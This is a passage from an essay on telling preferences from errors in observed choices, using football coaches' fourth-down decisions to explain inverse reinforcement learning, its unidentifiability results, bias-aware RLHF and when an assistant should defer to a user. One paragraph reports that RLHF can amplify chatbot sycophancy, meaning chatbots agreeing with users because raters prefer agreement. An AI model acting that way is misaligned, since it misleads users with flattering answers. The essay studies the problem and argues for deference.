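Coaches' errors have little or none of this two-sided pattern. Romer and, for later seasons, Brill and colleagues both found far more wrong kicks than wrong attempts. A taste for safety, a fear of blame or uniform pessimism about fourth-down attempts could each explain this imbalance, so the evidence that makes mistakes the best explanation of doctors' choices is largely missing for coaches.

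Rambachan's test would also be hard to apply to coaches. Nobody assigns fourth downs to coaches at random, and a coach keeps much the same players all season. The nearest thing to random variation may be the exact spot of the ball. Among plays recorded as fourth and 1, whether a team needs 20 inches or 50 is partly luck. A researcher could let a coach's preferences depend on the score, the time left and the field position, while assuming that he cares about a few inches only because they affect the chance of success. A coach who went for it on the longer distances and kicked on the shorter ones would then be ranking his chances wrongly.

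Most coaches would probably pass this test. In Lopez's tracking data, teams go for it more often when the true distance is shorter, as they should. Coaches do worse with the point spread, which should affect their decisions but barely does. That resembles the judges' weak reaction to differences in risk. But the favourite's coach may expect more blame for a failed gamble than the underdog's coach does, so it is hard to rule out that the spread affects his preferences.

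Even a perfect version of this test could miss the error analysts most suspect. A coach who underestimates every attempt by the same amount may still rank his opportunities correctly, so he would pass, as the uniformly pessimistic judge does.

Injuries to kickers might serve a similar purpose to the hospital's busy and quiet shifts. A team that loses its kicker during a game has to go for it when it would normally try a field goal. If those extra attempts succeed about as often as the calculations predict, coaches have been passing up good opportunities, but if they mostly fail, the coaches were right to kick. Such injuries are rare, though, so a researcher would need many seasons of data. The results would show only whether kicking was the worse choice, not why coaches made it.

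The laboratory methods are more promising because they could measure beliefs directly. Researchers could describe the same fourth-and-1 to two groups of coaches, tell one group that the team must go for it and the other that it may punt, and ask both to estimate the chance of success. If coaches are like Walker and colleagues' subjects, the second group will give lower estimates. Comparing both groups' estimates with the actual success rate would also reveal any general pessimism, which Rambachan's method can't detect.

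Researchers could then run a revision experiment, in which coaches would first say whether they want to follow the rule of choosing whatever gives the team the best chance of winning. The coaches would then make a series of fourth-down decisions, and the researchers would show them each choice that conflicted with the rule. The description of each play would have to state the odds as facts, because a coach who disputes the odds can keep his choice without revealing anything about his preferences. Following Herweg and colleagues, the researchers should show coaches all their decisions together and make it easy to reject the rule.

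The NFL has only 32 head coaches, so the researchers would need to recruit assistants and college coaches too. They would also need to keep the answers secret, because few coaches would want an owner to read that they cared about something besides winning. The researchers could test the effect of this secrecy by telling half the coaches that their employers would see their decisions and the other half that nobody would. Any extra kicks in the first group would come from concern about the employer. Kicks that coaches still chose in private, after seeing how much those kicks reduced their chance of winning, would be harder to attribute to career worries or ignorance of the odds.

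## Why choices alone cannot separate preferences from errors

An experimenter can ask a coach what he believes, but most observers have only a record of what he did. AI researchers have studied how much can be learned from such a record, even one that covers every situation the coach might face. They work on inverse reinforcement learning, which uses machine learning to infer an agent's reward function (a numerical description of what it wants) from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, and it is closely related to the inverse optimization that Sandholtz and colleagues applied to coaches.

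Researchers often want to recover the reward function rather than copy the behaviour, because a machine that copied a coach would copy his mistakes. A machine given his aims could make better decisions than he does and pursue those aims in situations he has never faced.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide behaviour into two parts. The reward function, R, is what the person wants. The planner, p, is whatever procedure turns those wants into action, including any false beliefs and bad reasoning. Together they produce a policy, π, which is a complete list of what the person would do in each situation:

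p(R) = π

The observer sees only π. Any planner and reward function that would produce it are compatible with the evidence.

In Romer's fourth-and-1 example, going for it has a 64 percent chance of leaving the team 6 percentage points more likely to win than if it had punted. Otherwise, the team is 4 points less likely to win than if it had punted. Three very different coaches would all punt here.

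| Coach | What he wants | How he chooses | Going for it | Punting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | To win, but counts each point lost three times | Takes the higher value, knowing the odds | 0.64 × 6 − 0.36 × 12 = −0.5 | 0 |
| Mistaken | To win | Takes the higher value, but thinks the chance of success is 37% | 0.37 × 6 − 0.63 × 4 = −0.3 | 0 |
| Perverse | The exact opposite of what the cautious coach wants | Takes the lower value, knowing the odds | 0.5 | 0 |

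An AI system that knew the true odds would still choose differently depending on which of these coaches it thought it was helping. It would punt to help the cautious coach and go for it to help the mistaken one. To help the perverse coach, it would also go for it, but with the play most likely to fail.

The cautious and mistaken coaches don't just happen to agree on this play. The cautious coach goes for it when

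p × gain > 3 × (1 − p) × loss,

where p now stands for the chance of success. Rearranging gives

[p / (1 − p)] / 3 > loss / gain.

The left side is the odds of success divided by three, which is also how the mistaken coach gets from 64 percent to 37. If he always misjudges the odds by this factor, the two coaches will make the same choice on every attempt that can only succeed or fail, whatever the stakes, so we could not tell them apart however many of these fourth-down choices we observed.

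### Ambiguity that more observation removes

Some uncertainty about what an agent wants is harmless, and some goes away with more data. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) call the harmless kind representational. A coach who gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss makes the same choices as one who gets 100 and 50, so either pair of numbers describes the coach's preferences equally well.

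They call an ambiguity experimental when it arises because an observer has seen the agent in too few situations. Suppose an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square X. It may care only about X, or it may also like square Y, which lies on one of the shortest paths. Moving the walls can show which. If the agent goes to Y when X is at least 11 steps away and Y at most 4, it must like Y, and the observer also learns something about how much. In Sandholtz and colleagues' model, a range of risk preferences fits a coach's punts, partly because of this kind of ambiguity.

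An experimenter who could freely redesign the environment would need few experiments. Amin and Singh's method first pairs up the states and has the agent choose one from each pair, halving the candidates for best and worst each time. It then offers a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the gambles until the agent is indifferent. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of one percent, this takes about 27 experiments, because each one tests many states at once.

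The method assumes that the agent chooses optimally. Suppose that a tie is worth exactly half a win to the mistaken coach, and an experimenter offers him either a certain tie or a gamble on winning. A coach who knew the odds would be indifferent when the gamble had a 50 percent chance of success. The mistaken coach thinks the odds are a third of what they really are, so he is indifferent when the true odds are 3 to 1, a 75 percent chance. The experimenter concludes that he values a tie at three-quarters of a win. More experiments would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong.

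### Every reward function fits every policy

The ambiguity gets much worse once the observer allows that the agent may be irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is trivial, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. A coach's record is therefore compatible with wanting to win, wanting to lose, or wanting something unrelated to the result. The theorem holds even when the observer knows the whole policy, so watching the coach for longer can't help.

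Armstrong and Mindermann also consider how badly an AI system could do if it acted on the wrong reward function. Regret is the reward an agent misses by not following the best policy. They apply a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who proved in 2017 that whatever policy the system follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst regret possible. With only two options, a system that knows nothing about what the coach wants can do no better in the worst case than flip a coin.

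No-free-lunch theorems like this one often matter little in practice, because nobody reasons without assumptions. Scientists also have endless theories that fit their data, and they choose among them partly by preferring simpler ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. More surprisingly, Armstrong and Mindermann claim that this rule doesn't let an observer separate preferences from errors.

### Whether the simplest explanation is the true one

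They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both, a quantity known as Kolmogorov complexity. For any policy, there are three "degenerate" pairs that fit it:

- The person wants nothing, and follows the policy anyway.
- The person wants, at every moment, to do exactly what the policy prescribes.
- The person wants to do anything but that, and always does what they want least.

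None of these sounds like a real coach, but all of them are simple. The shortest program for any compatible pair needs only a few extra lines to output the policy, and a few more to turn that policy into one of the degenerate pairs. So the program for a degenerate pair is never much longer than the one for the simplest compatible pair. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few symbols, so simplicity can barely distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

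Even a small difference in program length can matter. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves a pair's probability for each extra bit of program, so ten extra bits would make the reversed pair about a thousand times less likely. But which pair is shorter depends on the programming language, and even the general result holds only for languages in which these operations are short.

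Favouring the simplest explanation would mislead the observer only if the true pair were more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but don't prove it. They point out that any realistic account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. Irrelevant numbers, for example, affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A record of behaviour doesn't show that any of this is bias. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and nobody has found a simple procedure for deciding.

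This is the weakest part of their case. The true pair may be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. Suppose a coach really does maximise his chance of winning after cutting the odds to a third. Stating that rule may then be the shortest way to describe his thousands of decisions. A program for the coach who wants nothing would need the same rule to generate the list he follows, so it would be slightly longer. If people's brains do contain something like separate wants and reasoning, Occam's razor might therefore identify them.

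It still wouldn't settle the dispute about coaches, because the cautious and mistaken coaches are about equally simple. Each differs from a coach who makes no errors by only one number. The cautious coach multiplies the losses by three, and the mistaken coach divides the odds by three.

Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the person who wants nothing, because simulating that person takes about as long as running the policy. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them. However, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote an introduction to *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's more accessible version of the argument, notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He regards it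 as only suggestive about the methods machine-learning researchers use to favour simple models.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Most researchers avoid the theorem by assuming a planner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, analyse the three most common assumptions. One is that people always choose the best option. Another, Boltzmann rationality, is that they choose better options more often, with

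probability of an option ∝ e^(β × value of the option),

where a higher β means fewer slips. The third, maximal causal entropy, is similar but adds a bonus for keeping one's choices random.

If either of the assumptions about noisy choice is exactly right, the remaining ambiguity about a coach's reward function doesn't change how it ranks policies. An observer can't tell whether the coach gets his reward earlier or later, as long as the changes cancel out, or how the reward for an action is divided among its possible results, as long as the average is the same.

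An observer learns less about the preferences of a perfectly rational coach than about those of one who sometimes errs, because the perfectly rational coach always picks the best option. Two coaches might both go for it on a certain fourth down, even though one's second choice is to punt and the other's is to try a field goal. If they occasionally slipped and took their second choices, the observer would see this difference.

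When the assumption is wrong, the inferred reward function can be wrong too. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. Most unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. For all three assumptions, they prove that any error, however small, about what the person's actions lead to can produce an inferred reward function about 0.5 or more from the true one.

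For example, a coach gets 10 for a successful attempt, 0 for a failed one and 5 for a punt. He believes that attempts work 40 percent of the time, so going for it is worth 4 to him and he punts. An observer who assumes that he knows the true figure, 64 percent, would calculate that going for it was worth 6.4 to him and would reject the true reward function. But one that gives −5 for success and 10 for failure fits, because

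0.64 × (−5) + 0.36 × 10 = 0.4,

which is less than 5. The observer could conclude that the coach wants his attempts to fail.

A gap of 24 percentage points is large, but a gap of one point can change the best choice if the rewards are large. With rewards of 610 for success and −400 for failure, going for it is also worth 4 on average when attempts work 40 percent of the time. At 41 percent, it is worth 14.1, and going for it becomes better than punting.

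The same thing can happen with the discount rate, which is how much less a person values a reward for each step they have to wait. Suppose one option gives a reward of 200 now and a loss of 200 at the next step. If each step of delay reduces a reward or loss to 99 percent of its value, the option is worth 200 − 198 = 2. At 98 percent, it is worth 4. If the alternative is worth 3, an error of one percentage point in the discount rate reverses the choice.

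Small errors in the behavioural record can also reverse the inferred preference. Under Boltzmann rationality, a coach who goes for it 51 percent of the time slightly prefers going for it, and one who goes for it 49 percent of the time slightly prefers punting. Excluding reward functions that are close to zero doesn't solve the problem, because a reward function can be large overall while nearly all of it has no effect on any choice.

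These are worst cases with unrealistic rewards, such as 610 for gaining a yard. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of the problems, provided that the true one isn't excluded. Under the noisy assumptions, an observer who is wrong only about how often people slip will still rank policies correctly. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and others in which more accurate models of human behaviour led to smaller errors in the inferred reward. So improving the model seems to help, though there is no guarantee.

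### Whether ordinary knowledge of people is enough

Common sense might be enough to separate preferences from errors, since people watching a football game don't usually wonder whether the coach is perverse. A commenter on Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* makes this argument about his own behavior. He had picked up a knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and he thought this was reason enough to discard any reward function on which he wanted to be stabbed.

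Armstrong replied that particular reward functions are easy to rule out, but a huge number would remain, many of them simpler than the true one. Someone who kept adding examples until only the true one was left would in effect be specifying it by hand. The commenter objected that a single test rules out a large share of the harmful reward functions, and the two never agreed on how many tests would be enough.

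The commenter is right that common sense rules out absurd cases such as the perverse coach, if we assume that coaches would rather win than lose and aren't systematically trying to defeat their own aims. But the cautious coach and the mistaken coach both satisfy these assumptions, so we still can't tell them apart.

A comment on *reward learning summary* proposes a more general rule. It would score each planner by how well it does with randomly chosen reward functions, and treat planners with higher scores as more likely to exist, roughly as evolution might favour them. The perverse planner would score very badly, but the mistaken planner would also score lower than the accurate one, so the rule would count in favour of the cautious coach. It would do so by assuming that people are usually competent, which critics of coaches dispute.

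Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like these normative, because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and can't come from observation alone. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must share many such assumptions. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) traces them to theory of mind, the capacity to interpret other people, partly by imagining oneself in their place.

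That explains why the assumptions seem obvious, but not why they should be true. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a famous puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Nielsen and Rehbeck assume in their revision experiments that the later answer is the better one. Most people would probably accept this, but it is still a normative assumption.

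The wrong planner and reward function can predict everything a person does and still be wrong about what that person wants. Physicists also rely on assumptions that their data don't require, but a wrong physical theory will usually make a false prediction eventually.

It is an open question how many normative assumptions an AI system would need. Armstrong hopes that a few labelled examples of biases and preferences might be enough for a system to make sense of psychology papers and novels, which contain far more information. He also describes a pessimistic case in which biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to be enough. For example, people can be willing to pay more for a chocolate because they have seen a high number or because it tastes better. We call the first a bias and the second a preference, though their effects on behaviour are very similar.

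The split between preferences and errors may be partly artificial. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether human behaviour is well described as the approximate maximisation of a reward function. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, points out that people value things in many ways, and asks which of these an AI system should learn. A coach may want to win, dread being blamed and wish he didn't care about blame. Whether the dread belongs in his reward function or his planner depends partly on how the observer will use the answer.

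### What outside evidence adds

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out recovering a person's reward function from behaviour alone, with no assumptions about the planner. It still allows that people have preferences and that we can learn them, sometimes with only one assumption. If we assume that a coach knows the odds, we can infer from his punts how he weighs losses. We could instead assume that he weighs gains and losses equally, and infer what he believes about the odds. Rambachan's test of judges reaches a more limited conclusion because it makes a weaker assumption, about which facts may affect a judge's preferences.

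An observer can also ask the coach to estimate the chance of success. A coach who says 37 percent is probably mistaken, while one who says 64 percent and still punts is probably cautious. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes something similar for people who evaluate AI systems, using a model of what the evaluators believe to interpret their feedback.

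But the coach's answer is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. He might understate the odds to excuse a punt. Armstrong notes that a system could treat everything people have written about their own minds as mere "speech acts", which people perform for some purpose and which need not be true. To learn anything from the coach's answer, we have to assume he is being honest or give him a reason to be. For example, we could pay him for accurate forecasts, which assumes only that he wants the money more than he wants to look right. That is still an assumption about what he wants, but a much safer one than assuming he punts because he wants to.

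Sammy Martin, a commenter on Armstrong's *Learning human preferences*, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If a coach punts but approves when another coach goes for it in the same situation, something other than his preferences may explain the difference. This works only if the same preferences determine both what he does and what he approves of, but a coach who fears for his own job may approve of someone else's gamble.

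Looking inside the decision-maker could provide more evidence. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want to win his money and think he is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think his confidence means he does hold them. Someone who could read her thoughts as a computer program might be able to tell which calculation led to the call, but they would first have to know what the parts of the program meant.

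Even then, they might not know which parts counted as preferences. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes a simple agent that presses one button until somebody flips a switch, and then presses another. We know its entire program, but not whether the switch overrode its preferences, freed it to act on them, or changed them. Similarly, if a coach starts going for it after the team's owner promises not to fire him, we could know everything that happened in his head and still disagree about whether his old fear reflected one of his aims or interfered with them.

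## How AI systems infer aims from imperfect choices

Anyone who builds a system that learns from people's choices has to assume something about the mistakes people make. Most developers assume that these mistakes are random, which works badly for someone who makes the same mistake every week.

### Treating mistakes as random noise

The usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options more often. With two options, A and B, the formula is

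P(choosing A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B))).

The number β measures how reliably the person chooses the higher-valued option. If A is worth one unit more than B, a person with a β of 1 chooses A 73 percent of the time, and a person with a β of 3 chooses it 95 percent of the time. A person with a β of 0 chooses between them at random.

In this model, even the least reliable person chooses the better option half the time, so the formula can't describe someone who usually chooses the worse one. Romer found that on fourth and goal from the 2-yard line, teams kicked all nine times, although going for it was better. If coaches wanted only to win and their errors were random, the chance of nine kicks would be at most (1/2)^9, or 1 in 512. A system that is free to adjust the reward function will conclude instead that coaches value the field goal more. If coaches kick 90 percent of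 the time in its data and it assumes that β is 1, it will estimate the kick's extra value to them as ln 9, or about 2.2 units. More data of the same kind will only make it more confident in this conclusion.

Developers use the same formula to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score answers so that the formula predicts these comparisons. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that developers usually hold β constant, as if every rater were equally reliable on every question.

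If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model will score agreement highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces chatbots' habit of agreeing with users to this bias in raters' preferences, and argues that further training can amplify the bias but doesn't create it. The raters' comparisons don't show whether they enjoy agreement or just fail to notice that the agreeable answer is wrong.

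### Modelling false beliefs and temptation

Consider someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A system that assumes random slips will correctly predict that this person will smoke tomorrow, and wrongly conclude that smoking is what they value. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use this example to argue for modelling particular kinds of error. They chose two, false beliefs and a form of impatience called hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's present value is

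reward / (1 + k × delay),

where k measures how impatient the person is. With a k of 1 and delays in days, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow, by 100 to 55. But $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days, by 3.44 to 3.23. This person will plan to wait for the larger sum, then change their mind on the thirtieth day.

Evans and colleagues applied this to a person walking across a small map to find lunch. Suppose a vegetarian café is worth 18 to her and is five steps away, while a donut shop on the way is worth 10 and is three steps away. At the start, distance reduces these values to 18/6 = 3 for the café and 10/4 = 2.5 for the donut shop, so she sets off for the café. When she reaches the donut shop's door, the donut is worth its full 10 and the café, now two steps away, only 18/3 = 6, so she goes in. If she could foresee this, she might take a longer route that avoids the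 shop.

Their system considers many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and random noise, and calculates how probable each is given the observed walks. In one test, one person took three walks, two ending at a donut shop and one reaching the café by the longer route. A model that didn't account for impatience inferred that she preferred donuts. The fuller model gave a 59 percent probability that she preferred the café, because a person who liked donuts best would have had little reason for the detour.

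Evans and colleagues also asked 50 people about the same walks, and 54 percent thought the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this is weak evidence that people reason as the model does. Two other experiments are more informative. When 120 people knew that the walker had accurate beliefs and usually ate at the café, they rated temptation as the best explanation. People who knew neither fact more often explained the walks by false beliefs or a simple preference.

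A similar system still couldn't tell a coach who underestimates the odds of success from one who gives losses triple weight, because the two make the same choices.

### Learning how a person plans

Evans and colleagues had to decide in advance which biases to include. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to have a neural network learn the bias from data instead. They worried that if the researcher chose the wrong bias, the system would infer the wrong aim. For example, a student may start a paper a month early, expect it to take two weeks and still miss the deadline. A system that assumes impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

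Armstrong and Mindermann had already proved that nobody can recover a person's aims without assumptions about how that person plans. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and either that the person is close to rational or that the researcher already knows the person's aims in some of the tasks. A researcher might create a task with a known aim by paying a coach to win a football video game in private. If he still punts too often, he is probably misjudging the odds, and a system could correct for that when analyzing his decisions in real games, provided he thinks the same way in both.

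The test used 8,000 simulated demonstrations on maps of 14 by 14 squares, with rewards or penalties on seven squares of each map. The simulated people were rational, impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and each type was simulated with and without random slips. Shah and colleagues inferred the rewards from the demonstrations, planned the best route for the inferred rewards and measured what share of the achievable true reward that route collected.

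| How the system treated the person | Share of achievable reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choices | 67.0% |
| Assumed random slips | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner, starting from a rational one | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner from 7,000 cases with known aims | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The system in the last row was very good at predicting behaviour but learned almost nothing about what the person wanted. When the person was rational, it predicted 72 percent of their moves on new maps, compared with 64 percent for the system that started from a rational planner. A researcher who judged these systems by their predictions would therefore have picked the one that was worst at inferring aims.

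Learning the planner also lost some of the reward, because the neural network planned only approximately. For a rational person, an exact planner recovered 98.1 percent of the reward, while the network that learned from known cases recovered 86.9 percent. That loss is about as large as the average gain from learning the bias instead of assuming random slips. Shah and colleagues concluded that systems would need to combine some flexibility with some built-in knowledge of human biases. Their networks date from 2019, so the loss might be smaller now.

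### When a bias makes aims easier to see

A biased person's aims can be easier to infer than a rational person's. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a driving simulation in which each driver had one of four sets of aims, which differed in how much they valued speed. Far-sighted drivers merged between two other cars whatever their aims. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake, while the other short-sighted drivers merged. An observer who knows that a driver is short-sighted can therefore learn something about how much the driver values speed by seeing whether the driver merges or overtakes.

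With four possibilities, an observer who knows nothing gives the true aims a probability of 25 percent. The observer still gave them about 25 percent after watching the far-sighted driver, but about 50 percent after watching the most short-sighted one.

Chan and colleagues found similar effects in 20 small, randomly generated decision problems. Every kind of irrationality they tried, except a version of prospect theory, made aims easier to infer at some strength. That version is close to what Urschel and Zhuang attributed to coaches.

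These inferences depend on the observer having the right model of the bias. Chan and colleagues found that treating systematic bias as random slips could give worse results than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the original guess. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often good enough. For example, the mistaken coach divides the true odds by three. A system that models him as dividing them by two will attribute the remaining factor of 1.5 to a dislike of losses, which is a much smaller error than concluding that he gives losses three times their actual weight.

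These tests used simulated people because, as Chan and colleagues point out, researchers working with real people would have to infer their true aims before checking a system's answers, and would never find out if they had misunderstood the people's biases.

### How much a slightly wrong model matters

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how much small errors in the model distort the inferred aims. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found that the distortion can be very large. They proved that for any set of observed choices, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred reward function is badly wrong. Their proof relies on the person departing from the model at exactly the observed choices, which they consider unlikely in practice.

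Their more hopeful result is a limit on the error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of behaviour.

The constant c is larger when a person's choices point more clearly to one reward function. Halving the error in the model halves the limit. The result holds only if behaviour depends smoothly on the reward. Roughly, this means that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should never switch to vanilla because chocolate got better.

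Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The system had to infer where the pad was, and an observer who took these players for skilled pilots could easily think they were aiming for where they crashed. The system's error fell steadily as the researchers replaced the assumption of near-perfect piloting with more of the players' real behaviour.

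This is encouraging, but the researchers knew where the pad was, and nobody has an equivalent record of what coaches want. Hong and colleagues also assume that enough data would identify one reward function. Skalse and Abate argue that this is false in most real cases, and they also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between reward functions. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for winning are very close by that measure, but the first describes a coach who wants to win and the second describes one who wants to lose.

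### Giving less weight to biased ratings

Horter and colleagues apply some of these ideas to chatbot training. They let β vary, so that comparisons that look biased count for less. A second language model estimates the probability, D, that a rater's choice reflects a known bias, and the formula for β becomes

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to a half, and k is how sharply it falls. With a θ of 0.5 and a k of 10, for instance, a comparison with a D of 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02. If we treat these numbers as weights, one sound comparison counts for more than three biased ones put together.

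They tested this on questions designed to trigger 29 kinds of bias, each with a sound answer and a biased one, and simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. Before this training, the language model gave the sound answer 42.4 percent of the time. Training with a fixed β cut that to 1.8 percent, while training with the variable β raised it to 67.6 percent.

The method depends on the second model identifying the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that it identified more than 85 percent of the time, the variable β improved accuracy by over 80 percentage points over the fixed one. For the four that it identified less than 55 percent of the time, the improvement was at most one point.

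That is a serious limitation for fourth downs, where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. A language model trained on twenty years of articles about timid coaches might label every punt biased, including the correct ones. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. But psychologists have repeatedly documented loss aversion too, and a coach may knowingly endorse his own.

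### Whether an assistant should question a choice

An AI assistant can talk to the person whose aims it is inferring, but it still brings its own assumptions about people. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked language models from 2024 to predict what people chose in 9,831 pairs of gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choice that had the highest average payoff, compared with only 0.48 for people's real choices. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, GPT-4o came closer to what the humans had done.

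People make the same assumption about one another. In a separate task, GPT-4o guessed what someone wanted from what they had chosen, and its guesses had a correlation of 0.97 with human guesses. Like most people, an assistant of this kind would probably take a punt as a sign that the coach wanted to punt. Newer models may be better at this.

Watching the user for longer may not help. Suppose a coach puts four in ten of his successes down to luck and counts them as failures. Plays that work 64 percent of the time seem to him to work 38 percent of the time, which is below the 40 percent he needs, so he punts. An accurate coach whose plays worked 38 percent of the time would do the same. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that an observer who sees only choices can't tell such people apart, as long as the distortion is fixed. In the paper's simulations,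 classifiers were right 50 percent of the time. Football analysts could detect this particular error because they also see how the plays turn out, but an assistant often sees only what a user chose.

Biechy and colleagues found that an observer who intervenes can detect confirmation bias, in which people discount bad news about an option they already believe in. In their simulation, the observer made the favoured option fail repeatedly. Unbiased users gave it up, while biased users kept choosing it. The observer could reliably tell them apart after 16 rounds. Biechy and colleagues say that nobody should fabricate outcomes for real people, and that even 16 real failures in a row would drive users away. They recommend low-stakes tests that users have agreed to, with evidence that users can check. Showing a coach the real success rates would meet that standard.

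Some researchers have written down how an assistant should behave when a user seems to be making a mistake. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models to follow a written specification, includes an instruction that when a request carries risks the user may have overlooked, the assistant should "make those risks clear and then respect their choice". *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether assistants correct users' misinformation and whether they leave important decisions, such as quitting a job, to the user. In early trials, the models always left these decisions to the user, so the researchers made the test harder by having users give reasons why the assistant should decide, such as being too stressed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people lose control of their own decisions when they use language models, lists replies that help users keep that control, such as suggesting they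 ask a doctor or asking what matters most to them.

This advice fits the coach's case well. An assistant can tell him that his plays work 64 percent of the time, not 37 percent, without taking a view on whether he should count losses three times.

### Showing the coach the numbers

Suppose an AI assistant recommends going for it on Romer's fourth and 1, but the coach wants to punt. The assistant should first check its own benchmark, because the 64 percent figure is a league average and this team may need nearly two yards or have an injured lineman.

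The coach's past decisions may also help distinguish a mistake from a hidden objective. If he went for it more often after signing a long contract, he was probably protecting his job before. If he did so after his staff privately gave him better figures, he had probably misjudged the odds. Published figures are weaker evidence because they also change what critics say, which could sway a coach who is protecting his job.

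Next, the assistant can show him the cost, which is that punting lowers his chance of winning from 53.4 percent to 51. Suppose it starts by thinking that a mistake and a deliberate choice are equally likely. Suppose also that 70 percent of mistaken coaches change their minds when they see the numbers, and 10 percent of deliberate ones do. If this coach changes his mind, the probability that he had been mistaken is

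(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 87.5 percent.

If he refuses, it is

(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 25 percent.

The rates are invented, and the result depends on how far apart they are. If half of the deliberate coaches would give in because they don't like arguing with a computer, a change of mind raises the probability of a mistake only to 58 percent. If both kinds of coach give in equally often, a change of mind doesn't affect that probability. Nielsen and Rehbeck had this problem when their online subjects revised their choices as often to fit an absurd rule as a sensible one. The assistant can reduce the pressure to give in by presenting the figures without a recommendation.

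A refusal is also ambiguous, because the coach may not believe the figures. The assistant should ask him for his own estimate of the chance of success. If he says 35 percent, the assistant can infer little from his refusal about what he wants.

The assistant also shouldn't treat a coach's repeated refusals as independent evidence. If it did, a second refusal would lower the probability of a mistake from 25 percent to 10. But a coach who distrusts the model will refuse every week for the same reason, so later refusals add almost no information.

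It might seem obvious that an assistant should defer to the coach when the probability of a mistake is only 25 percent. But an assistant that simply maximised average value would overrule him. If he is mistaken, going for it is worth 2.4 points to him. If he knowingly counts losses three times, it costs him about 0.5. The average is

0.25 × 2.4 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.2 points in favour of going for it.

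This calculation treats a point for the mistaken coach as equal to a point for the cautious one, and nothing in their behaviour justifies that. Doubling all of a coach's values would not change any of his choices. But if we double the cautious coach's values, he loses about 1 point by going for it, and the average becomes 0.15 points against going for it. The case for overruling the coach therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of units, which seems to me a good reason to let him decide once he has seen the numbers.

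### Whose aim the system should serve

If the assistant establishes beyond doubt that the coach knows the odds and punts to protect his job, its next step should depend on whom it is working for.

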